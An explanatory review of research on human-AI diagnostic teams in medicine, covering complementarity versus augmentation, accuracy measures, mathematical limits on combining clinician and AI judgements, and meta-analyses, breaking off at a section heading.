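# Why human-AI diagnostic teams often fail to outperform their best member

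## What it means for a diagnostic team to beat its best member

Diagnostic AI systems take a medical image or a patient's record and return a probability of disease, a mark on a suspicious area, or the name of a condition. A clinician usually sees that output and makes the final decision. Clinicians and software tend to make different mistakes, so each could in principle catch some of the other's. Researchers have therefore tested many pairs against the clinician alone and the software alone, and have often found that the pair beats the clinician but not the software.

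Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether software helps people detect a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung, on chest X-rays. Their study, *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, took place at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Eighteen readers, from board-certified radiologists to radiographers in their first year of work, rated 125 X-rays without the software and again with it a month later. The software displayed a second copy of the X-ray with a heat map over the suspicious area and a likelihood between 1% and 100%. Ho and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. With the software, the board-certified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933, still below the 0.965 that the software scored alone.

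The radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but not as well as the AI alone. The same was true in all six groups of readers. Junior radiographers improved the most, from 0.607 to 0.837, but still scored below the AI. The AI's lead over unaided readers was statistically significant in every group except the board-certified one, so it is uncertain whether the AI or that group was better at diagnosis.

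### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that the assisted clinician performs better than the unaided clinician. Complementarity means that the team performs better than its best member, which is either the unaided clinician or the AI alone, whichever does better on the same cases and measure. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and explains that augmentation is the relevant comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where automation is possible, people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams usually have complementarity in mind, since otherwise they could just use the better of the two. On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed augmentation but fell short of complementarity.

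An example with 25 cases from Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, shows the difference between augmentation and complementarity. The AI alone gets 13 cases wrong and the human alone gets 15 wrong; they both get 5 of the same cases wrong. A team that made 14 errors would achieve augmentation, because it made fewer errors than the human, but not complementarity, because it made more than the AI. The team in the example makes 9 errors, fewer than either the human or the AI alone.

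The human has the right answer on 8 of the AI's 13 errors, so a team that picked the right answer whenever either member had it would make only 5 errors. A team could get even those 5 right by reaching an answer that neither member had alone. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no tumour. Once the radiologist sees which part of the scan drove the AI's output, the two together might conclude that the tumour is benign. Their team, which makes 9 errors, corrects 3 of the 8 AI errors on which only the human was right and 3 of the 5 on which neither was, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right. The net result of working together depends on both the errors it removes and the new ones it creates.

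Hemmer and colleagues trace the different mistakes that team members make to differences in information and capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while image-reading software may have only the pixels. Even with the same information, two diagnosticians can process it differently.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, which compares the team on each case with whichever member had the better answer to that case. In the 25-case example, the team would have to make fewer than 5 errors, rather than fewer than 13. A team that only chooses between the clinician's answer and the AI's can match this benchmark but can never beat it. Most research uses the looser benchmark, which compares totals over the whole set of cases.

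In clinical studies, some human-AI teams beat their best member and others don't. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) does this kind of count for seven studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. In a study of knee MRI scans with a simulated AI, radiologists were right 76% of the time unaided, the AI 80%, and the radiologists' final answers 77%. The AI was right and the radiologist wrong in 284 of 1,548 readings, and the radiologist switched to the right answer in only 46 of them. In a study of spinal fractures with a real AI, the doctors were right 79% of the time alone, the AI 78%, and the two together 88%. The AI was right and the doctor wrong in 47 of 288 readings, and the doctor's final answer was right in 38 of them. The spinal study used just 12 X-ray images, so the 9-point gain could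 easily be different with another 12.

Studies that don't report the AI's score alone can show only augmentation. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers' AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909 with assistance. This gain amounts to complementarity only if 0.909 also exceeds the AUC of the AI alone on the same scans.

Complementarity does not guarantee good medicine. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that two poor diagnosticians can complement each other and still perform poorly as a team. The measure also does not count the extra time and effort the team needs, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. No one can tell at the moment of decision whether a team has achieved complementarity, because calculating it requires the true diagnoses.

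### Measures of accuracy

Researchers score diagnoses against a reference standard, such as a biopsy result, the patient's later course, or the verdict of an expert panel. In the pneumothorax study, the standard was the judgement of one thoracic radiologist with 25 years' experience, who had later X-rays, CT scans and clinical records that the readers did not have. Ho and colleagues also excluded patients with uncertain records or no follow-up X-ray. This made the standard more trustworthy, but probably removed some of the ambiguous patients for whom a second opinion would matter most.

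In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, at or above which a woman gets more extensive surgery. ADNEX put 578 of the women at or above that threshold.

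Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test clears. ADNEX cleared 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a specificity of 64%.

Both figures are for the 10% threshold. A higher threshold would flag fewer women, so specificity would rise and sensitivity would fall. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of women without cancer who are flagged (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher probability of cancer than a randomly chosen woman without it. For ADNEX, the AUC was 0.91. Researchers can draw the same curve for human readers who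 grade their confidence, as the readers in Kaohsiung did on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the tumours it rates at 70% are malignant. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. ADNEX ranked the women well, yet there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. A clinician working with a model has to weigh its 70% against a personal impression of the case, and if 90% of tumours with that rating are malignant, even careful weighing goes wrong.

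### Why the best member can change

Whether the human or the AI is the best member depends partly on the measure. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists read children's abdominal X-rays for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 81.7%. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 49.7% and a specificity of 77.1%. With the AI's help, their specificity rose to 93%, above both, while their sensitivity was 47.6%, below both. The team therefore achieved complementarity in specificity but not even augmentation in sensitivity. Neither measure seems fair by itself, since a stricter threshold would also have raised the AI's specificity while causing it to miss more children with the condition. Comparing AUCs avoids this problem, though a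 clinic still has to choose a threshold.

Often one member of the team is more sensitive and the other more specific. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (2023), the AI beat unaided readers on AUC (0.912 against 0.842) and on sensitivity, but the readers were more specific. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (2024), a review of lung cancer screening by CT, AI working alone had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023), which compared 204 radiologists with eight commercial systems on X-rays and mammograms, found the reverse. The radiologists were far more sensitive (91% against 71%) and the AI was slightly more specific (93% against 90%).

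The mix of cases also matters. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, while a clinician has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. Both assess 1,000 patients.

| | Correct when 500 patients have the disease | Correct when 20 patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 875 | 851 |
| Clinician | 850 | 946 |

The best member by overall accuracy has switched, although neither the doctor nor the AI has changed. The AI still finds 18 of the 20 sick patients and the doctor finds 15, so a doctor who worries most about missing disease might still prefer the AI. Experiments usually include a far higher proportion of sick patients than ordinary practice does. In Kaohsiung, 42% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and Ho and colleagues deliberately included many X-rays with skin folds, which can look like a pneumothorax.

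The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on how hard the cases are and how people read them. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, summarise a review of AI in mammography. In reader studies, AI had a higher pooled AUC than radiologists (0.87 against 0.81), but it was only about level with the decisions radiologists had made on consecutive women in real screening programmes. Case mix is a likely reason for the difference, but it may not be the only one, because radiologists in a clinic also work under different conditions from volunteers in a study.

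### Arrangements for sharing the work

"Team" covers several different ways of working. The simplest is to show the clinician the AI's output during the reading, as in Kaohsiung. The clinician sees the image and the heat map together and alone makes the decision. Nobody learns what the clinician would have said without the AI.

Alternatively, the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it, so researchers can trace every change for better or worse. All seven studies in Campagner and colleagues' analysis worked like this. A breast screening service can do something similar with a panel of readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which two readers judged each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's opinion. Senior readers looked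 again, with the AI's marks in view, only if the panel had decided not to recall the woman for further tests and the AI's opinion was to recall her. Because this extra review can only add recalls, it can catch missed cancers but cannot reduce false alarms.

Many European programmes already use double reading, in which two radiologists judge the same mammogram and resolve any disagreement through discussion or a third reader. An AI can replace one of the two. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found this to be the most common design in their review, usually with a second radiologist arbitrating when the AI and the first radiologist disagree. Another version has no arbitration and recalls the woman if either the AI or the radiologist recommends it, which favours sensitivity over specificity. A more cautious design, in *Assessing artificial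 intelligence in breast screening* (2025), accepts the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that no recall is necessary.

In triage, the AI sorts the cases before anyone reads them. Sossavi and colleagues describe gatekeeper schemes, in which no human reads the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. They also describe a less drastic scheme used in MASAI, a large Swedish trial, in which a radiologist read every mammogram and the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

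Under deferral, a rule sends each case to either the clinician or the AI, and neither sees the other's answer. Some triage schemes come close to this, because the AI clears the lowest-scoring cases and recalls the highest-scoring ones by itself, leaving the rest to radiologists. The researchers Rajpurkar and Topol have proposed a mixed version in which the AI reads some cases, radiologists read others, and both read the rest, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Under deferral, no clinician has to judge whether to believe the AI on a particular case. The difficulty is instead in designing a rule that predicts whether the clinician or the AI will be right.

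### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical work can establish what a team could gain from two sets of answers with given errors, but not whether real doctors will gain it. Experiments can test for complementarity because they can score the clinician, the AI and the pair on the same cases. But they are less realistic, since no patient's care depends on the answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the set-ups researchers choose may not resemble those in practice. Clinic records come from real patients, but they often contain only the decision the clinician made with the software on, and a patient who goes home with a clear result may never have the biopsy that would reveal a mistake. Randomised trials can show whether a screening programme finds more cancers or recalls fewer healthy women once it uses AI. But a trial that compares AI-supported reading with ordinary reading tests augmentation,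 and unless it also measures the AI alone, it cannot show whether the radiologists and the AI together beat the better of the two.

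## Mathematical results on when a combination can beat its best member

### The guarantee for an ideal Bayesian

An ideal Bayesian starts with a probability, such as how common a disease is among similar patients, and revises it exactly as the rules of probability require when evidence arrives. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal Bayesian's expected results. A doctor who reasons this way and sees an AI's output can still make the decision she would have made without it. She gains by switching when an output makes a different decision better, and otherwise she loses nothing.

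The same argument applies to the AI, because a doctor who sees both opinions could always copy the AI's. An ideal Bayesian with both sources therefore does at least as well on average as the best member, and does better if combining them improves any decisions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that if complementarity fails when the AI provides new information, the cause must be how people use the AI.

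They give an example of how large the gain can be. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million have a disease, and that the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Each then flags 700 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a person flagged by the doctor has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease, as does a person flagged by the AI. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag alone would justify it. But if the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, 490 sick people and only about 100 healthy ones are flagged by both. A patient with two flags therefore has an 83% chance of having the disease.

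Suppose instead that the doctor and the AI always flag the same people. The second flag then adds nothing, and the chance stays at 6.5%. Two flags look the same to the doctor in both situations, so she can't tell whether the right number is 83% or 6.5% unless she knows how her mistakes relate to the AI's. The Bayesian guarantee assumes that knowledge, and most of the results below concern what happens without it.

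### Counting disagreements

For yes-or-no diagnoses, counting cases shows what a team has to do to beat its best member. Suppose a clinician and an AI have each diagnosed the same 1,000 cases alone.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 130 | 70 |

The clinician gets 800 cases right and the AI gets 850. They agree on 790 cases, so a team that chooses between their answers must get the same 720 right and 70 wrong. The team's total therefore depends on how it settles the 210 disagreements. If it settled all of them correctly, it would get 930 cases right, which is the stricter benchmark that Ferrario uses.

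The AI is right in 130 of the 210 disagreements, so the team must choose the right answer in more than 130 (about 62%) to beat it. Tossing a coin would give the right answer in about 105, for a total of about 825, halfway between the two members' totals.

Suppose the clinician sees the AI's answers and accepts 65 of its 130 good corrections. She also keeps her own answer in 60 of the 80 cases where only she was right. Adding the 720 cases that both got right gives her 720 + 65 + 60 = 845 correct answers. This is better than the 800 she got alone, but worse than the 850 she would have got by copying the AI.

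She could beat the AI either by keeping 66 of her 80 good judgements while still accepting 65 good corrections, or by accepting 71 good corrections while still keeping 60 good judgements. But a clinician who accepts 50 or fewer of the 130 good corrections cannot beat the AI, even if she keeps all 80 of her good judgements. Cautious doctors risk this. The radiologists in the knee MRI study accepted only 16% of the AI's good corrections.

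The ceiling of 930 applies to teams that choose one of the two answers. When the answer is a measurement, averaging can do better than choosing. If a tumour is 20 mm wide and the clinician measures 17 mm while the AI measures 24 mm, their average of 20.5 mm is closer than either measurement. Ferrario proves that averaging cannot do this for the probability of a yes-or-no diagnosis. The truth is always 0% or 100%, so a probability between the two members' estimates is never closer to the truth than the better estimate. The team can beat both members on a case only if its probability is higher than both estimates or lower than both. Such a probability can be reasonable. For example, if half the patients have a disease and two independent opinions each put a patient's probability at 70%, together they justify 84%.

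### Shared errors and confidence

The clinician in the table errs on 200 of the 1,000 cases and the AI on 150. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 30 cases, and the ceiling would be 970. They are actually both wrong on 70, which gives an error correlation of 0.28. In the worst case, the clinician would also be wrong on all 150 of the AI's errors. The ceiling would then equal the AI's score of 850, so even a perfect judge of disagreements could not beat the AI.

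*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how far people and software share their errors. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and trucks, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The model infers underlying scores for the possible labels from each answer and estimates how strongly the two members' scores correlate. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

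A network could therefore be a more useful partner for a person than a second person would be, even if the network was less accurate than people. Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This test is different from beating the best member, and usually harder. Mixed pairs passed it only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

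Their formula shows why a large gap in ability is a problem. A member's signal strength is how clearly its scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, compared with the noise in those scores. A weaker member adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the two strengths. Suppose a doctor's signal is 60% as strong as the AI's. At a correlation of 0.6, the ideal combination is exactly as good as the AI alone. At 0.4, the doctor makes the combined signal 2% stronger than the AI's, and at zero, she makes it 17% stronger. A few bad decisions could easily wipe out the 2% gain, which assumes ideal weighting.

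Confidence ratings made a large difference. On the most distorted photographs, the mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the model used only their answers. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' scores instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, plus a correction for the labels each member tended to confuse, the pairs got 74.8% right. Confidence data let the model sometimes correctly favour the weaker member in a disagreement, when it could otherwise do little except favour the member with the better record.

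No participant had to make these judgements, because the model did the combining and was trained on photographs with known answers. A later paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, adapts the same method to language models and calculates their confidence from the probability they assign to each candidate text.

### Each member must be better on some kind of case

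A team can also settle disagreements according to the kind of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds, which might be sharp and blurry images, or early and late disease. The human has one average error on each kind and the algorithm has another. The three assume that the team's error on each kind lies between the two, so it depends on how much weight the human's judgement gets.

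In one example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The patients are split evenly between two types.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

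The team beats the algorithm because the doctor is much better on type 2 and gets most of the weight there. If the differences between them were smaller, the same weights would not be enough. For example, if the doctor's errors were 1.00 on type 1 and 0.50 on type 2, and the algorithm's were 0.35 and 0.65, their averages would be unchanged but the team's error would be 0.53. The team would then beat the doctor but not the algorithm, which is augmentation without complementarity. If the doctor instead got 90% of the weight on type 1, where the algorithm is better, and 10% on type 2, where the doctor is better, the team's error would be 0.79, worse than either member's.

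Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is also impossible if the weights are the same for every kind, because the team's average error then has to lie between the two members' averages. (This follows from their assumption about errors. It doesn't rule out the gain from averaging two measurements that err in opposite directions.)

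They also give an exact condition for the case where the algorithm is better on average. The team beats the algorithm when the covariance between the weight on the doctor and the doctor's relative advantage exceeds the algorithm's average advantage times the average weight on the doctor. The covariance measures how reliably the weight goes to the doctor where she is comparatively good, and the product is the average loss from giving weight to the weaker member. In the table, the covariance is 0.175 and the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The difference, 0.05, equals the team's gain over the algorithm.

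A combination can beat its best member even when the same cases are hard for both members. In another example from the same paper, the doctor's error is 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but the same weights still give an average error of 0.45. This is encouraging for medicine, where a blurry scan is likely to be hard for both doctor and algorithm.

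If a combination achieves complementarity in this model, at least one kind of patient gains nothing compared with seeing the doctor alone. If every kind gained, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, and complementarity would be impossible. In the table, the error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

The team also needs to recognise which kind of case it has. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 cases, 70 of the 210 disagreements involve patients with an earlier X-ray that only the clinician has seen. She is right on 45 of these and the AI on 25. On the other 140, she is right on 35 and the AI on 105. A team that followed the clinician on the 70 and the AI on the 140 would get 150 right, for a total of 870, which beats the AI. But if the team couldn't tell in which cases the clinician was likely to be right, its best policy would be to side with the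 AI every time, and it would gain nothing from the 80 disagreements on which she was right.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that deferral has the same difficulty. Even a rule learned from past cases has to reflect in detail where each member is better, which is impossible when the human's advantage comes from information unavailable to the rule. This is a problem because a doctor's private information is one of the main reasons to expect complementarity.

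### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed formula can safely combine the probabilities given by a doctor and an AI, even if both are well calibrated. The theorem covers every fixed rule that takes the members' calibrated probabilities and returns a yes or a no, such as averaging the probabilities and rounding, or following the more confident member. A rule counts as reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible set of cases, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity.

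The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain. Any rule that draws on both members more than this will do worse than either one alone on some set of cases.

In a small example, a clinician and an AI assess 45 patients and diagnose the disease when they put its probability above 0.5.

| Patients | Truth | Clinician's probability | AI's probability |
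|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Diseased | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Diseased | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The clinician and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The clinician gives 40 patients a probability of 0.9, and 36 of them (90%) have the disease. She gives the other 5 a probability of 0.2, and 1 of them (20%) has it. The same is true of the AI. Each gets 40 of the 45 patients right.

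When they disagree, the average of their probabilities is 0.55, so the team diagnoses disease, but all 8 of those patients are healthy. The team also misses the diseased patient whom both members rated at 0.2, so it gets 36 right, fewer than either member alone. Following the more confident member instead gives the same result, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is.

Assuming that patients are healthy whenever the two members disagree would get 44 right here, but the same rule does worse than either member alone in a second hospital with 55 patients. There, both members give 0.2 to 36 healthy patients and 0.9 to 1 healthy patient. The remaining 18 patients are diseased. The clinician gives 0.9 to 9 of them and 0.2 to the other 9, and the AI does the reverse. Both members are again perfectly calibrated, and each gets 45 right. Averaging now gets 54 right, while assuming that disagreements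 mean healthy patients gets only 36. The members report the same pairs of numbers in both hospitals, so a fixed rule based on those numbers must treat each pair the same way in both.

The general proof uses the same idea. If a rule doesn't always follow a particular member, it disagrees with that member on some set of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases in which the rule is wrong to disagree, so that it does worse than that member and no better than any other member. They do this for each member and then pool the cases. On the pooled cases, the rule does worse than every member.

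The problem is that calibration describes each member separately. In the first hospital, a 0.9 from the clinician means a 90% chance of disease on average, but no chance when the AI gives 0.2. The exception is certainty: if a calibrated AI gives a probability of exactly 1, every such patient has the disease, whatever the clinician thinks. Even a probability of 0.95 can change once the clinician's estimate is known. This suggests that one member could safely make the decisions while the other overrules them only when certain they are wrong. That requires the second member never to be wrong when certain, and few doctors or AI systems could meet that standard.

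The theorem doesn't contradict the Bayesian guarantee. An ideal Bayesian who knew how the probabilities were related in the first hospital would diagnose all 45 patients correctly. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues name two ways around this limit. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, where a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more than half the time. But no one can guarantee independence between a doctor and an AI that look at the same scan. The other is to learn from past cases how the two members' answers jointly relate to the truth.

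The theorem depends on measuring performance by counting right and wrong decisions. If a hospital instead scores the probabilities by their squared error, averaging is never worse than the worst member. In the first hospital, averaging even achieves complementarity on this measure, with an average squared error of 0.076 against 0.098 for each member alone, although applying the 0.5 threshold to the averaged probabilities leads to worse decisions.

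Another possible remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez argue in earlier theoretical work described by Nalisnick and colleagues. The AI's 90% predictions would then be right 90% of the time, whether the doctor was confident or doubtful. In the first hospital, such an AI could not give a probability of 0.9 to patients whom the clinician rates at 0.2, because none of those patients has the disease.

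### Uncertainty about the AI's quality

New software often arrives before anyone has measured how well it performs on local patients. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when it is still safe to use an AI whose quality is uncertain, which is a question about augmentation rather than complementarity.

In the main model, a person and an AI both estimate some quantity. The person knows how good her own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, which she can learn by running the AI many times. She knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's output follows the truth. She can adjust her own estimate slightly, using the part of the AI's output that her estimate did not predict. The question is whether any one adjustment would help for every quality of AI she considers possible.

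Combining a person's estimates with an AI's can improve on the person's alone if their errors are independent or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the shared error must be smaller than the AI's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. For example, if a fifth of the variation in a doctor's estimates is error, the shared error must be less than a fifth of the minimum covariance. This limit is close to zero for a very good doctor, so it is harder to be sure that an unfamiliar AI will help her than that it will help a less accurate doctor.

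Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on a set of 7,383 human forecasts of real-world questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something happens that no one expected. Telling the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the first task and to −0.34 on the second. The second was the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of task and prompt, and the gain in accuracy was small. These were forecasts and not diagnoses, so we can infer little about radiology from them, but they show that a capable AI may add very little to what people already think.

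### A proposed threshold for error correlation

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a single number that would tell a hospital in advance whether complementarity was possible. They consider rules that combine two members' answers and confidence, and claim that a team using such a rule can beat its best member only if the error correlation is below a threshold. For two members with the same accuracy *a*, they give the threshold as approximately *a*. Two doctors who are each right 80% of the time could then gain from each other only if their error correlation was below about 0.8.

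The threshold rules out nothing at the accuracies that matter in medicine, because it exceeds 1 there and no correlation can be greater than 1. For two equally accurate members, the full formula in the paper reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which equals *a* when both are guessing (*a* = 0.5). According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near that point. The threshold is already above 1 at 62% accuracy and reaches 3.2 at 80%. For the clinician and the AI with 800 and 850 correct answers, it is 3.15.

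Both versions of the threshold, *a* and *a*²/(1 − *a*), rise with accuracy, which implies the opposite of Guo and colleagues' explanation in words. They write that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, and that nearly perfect members need almost no error correlation.

An example also shows that an error correlation of 0.8 cannot be a general limit. Suppose two members are both right on 780 of 1,000 cases and both wrong on 180, and each is the only one right on 20. Each is 80% accurate, and their error correlation is 0.875. If the more confident member is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, following confidence gets 810 cases right, more than either member's 800. This example ignores the bell-shaped model of confidence that Guo and colleagues assume, but their proof sketch also suggests that 0.8 is not a general limit. The sketch places the threshold where the best possible choice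 in a disagreement is no better than always picking the more accurate member. When the members are equally accurate, always picking one is right in half of the disagreements, and in the sketch the best possible choice falls to that rate only as the correlation approaches 1.

Their data still support the weaker claim that shared errors seem to reduce what a team can gain. Among 4,000 pairings of people and networks on photographs, the 2,153 below the threshold beat their best member by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The 1,847 above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. A hospital should still count its own disagreements before relying on a formula to determine whether a gain is possible.

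### Overlapping information

The results so far mostly concern what a good rule could achieve. Amin and colleagues also account for how the doctor uses the AI. They show that the improvement from AI assistance equals the value of the AI's information minus a behavioural penalty. The value is what an ideal Bayesian with the doctor's knowledge would gain from seeing the AI's output. The penalty is the performance lost because the doctor's actual decisions differ from that ideal. If the penalty is larger than the value, the doctor does worse with the AI than without it. The equation holds exactly for squared error and some similar measures.

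To see when this happens, they model the doctor and the AI as each averaging a number of clues to form an estimate. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. It is probably high if the AI sees only the X-ray that a radiologist is also looking at, and it is lower if the AI draws on thousands of records that she has never read.

Their doctor's only mistake is to treat the AI's output as independent evidence. She knows how reliable she and the AI are, but when the AI agrees with her partly because it has used the same clues, she counts those clues twice. This is signal dependence neglect, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

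Their formulas can be applied to an example in which the doctor already has 60% of the AI's clues and has a precision of 1. Precision measures how reliable an estimate is and equals 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The table shows average squared errors, on a scale where someone who knows only the average patient scores 1.

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Ideal Bayesian |
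|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weak AI, the doctor does better alone. The AI's information would improve an ideal Bayesian's score by 0.008, but double-counting worsens the doctor's by 0.013. With an AI as good as the doctor, the gain rises to 0.056 and the loss to only 0.022, so the two together beat either alone. With the strongest AI, the doctor scores much better than she would alone, but the AI does better without her. That last row matches the common result in experiments. The ideal Bayesian beats the AI in that row too, though by only 0.003.

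The overlap determines which of these stages occur as the AI improves. When it is below 50%, even a weak AI helps the doctor, and complementarity lasts until the AI is good enough to do better alone. When it is somewhat above 50%, a weak AI does harm, a better one produces complementarity, and an even better one should work alone. When the overlap is very high (above 75% in the example), complementarity never occurs, and the best choice switches directly from the doctor to the AI once the AI becomes more reliable than the doctor.

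Amin and colleagues argue that as an AI improves, the overlap between its clues and the doctor's stays about the same if it keeps drawing on the same sources, because new clues from the same pool are as likely to be familiar to the doctor as the old ones were. They conclude that AI working alone will eventually outperform the doctor-AI team if the software keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Both conditions could fail. Doctors might learn which of the AI's clues they have already counted, or collect information that the AI does not have.

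The model also makes the generous assumption that the doctor knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Real doctors may trust it too much or too little, and experiments with radiologists have measured how much weight they actually give it. A doctor who gives the AI too little weight also performs worse, but for a different reason, and teaching her about overlap might make her trust the AI even less.

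### What the guarantee requires of clinicians

To be sure of doing at least as well as the best member, a clinician would have to meet several conditions:

- She needs a well-calibrated probability of her own. Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically bad at stating these, and she may also have seen the AI's output before forming one.
- She needs to know how accurate the AI is on patients like hers. Byun and Wilder point out that models constantly change, so what she learned about last year's version may be out of date.
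- She needs to know what each kind of disagreement means. An AI that flags a patient she would have cleared may deserve more trust than one that clears a patient she would have flagged, or less.
- She needs to know how much of the AI's output rests on things she has already taken into account. A probability or a heat map doesn't tell her this directly.
- She has to apply all of this to each patient, usually within minutes, and change her mind when the numbers require it.
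- She needs to find out who was right. In the 1,000 cases, siding with the AI was correct in 62% of disagreements. After 50 disagreements with known outcomes, her estimate of that figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so she could not yet tell whether the AI was usually right when they disagreed.

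## Meta-analyses of human-AI experiments

A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and find what makes it larger or smaller. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers human-AI teams in every field, not only medicine. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which gave 370 results because many experiments tested several versions of a team or used several measures.

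The literature search for *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) may have missed some medical studies. The search terms listed in a preprint of the paper include "experiment" and "user study" but not "reader study", a common name for tests in which doctors read the same scans with and without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also followed citations to and from the papers they included, so they could have found some of these studies that way.

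### Average results

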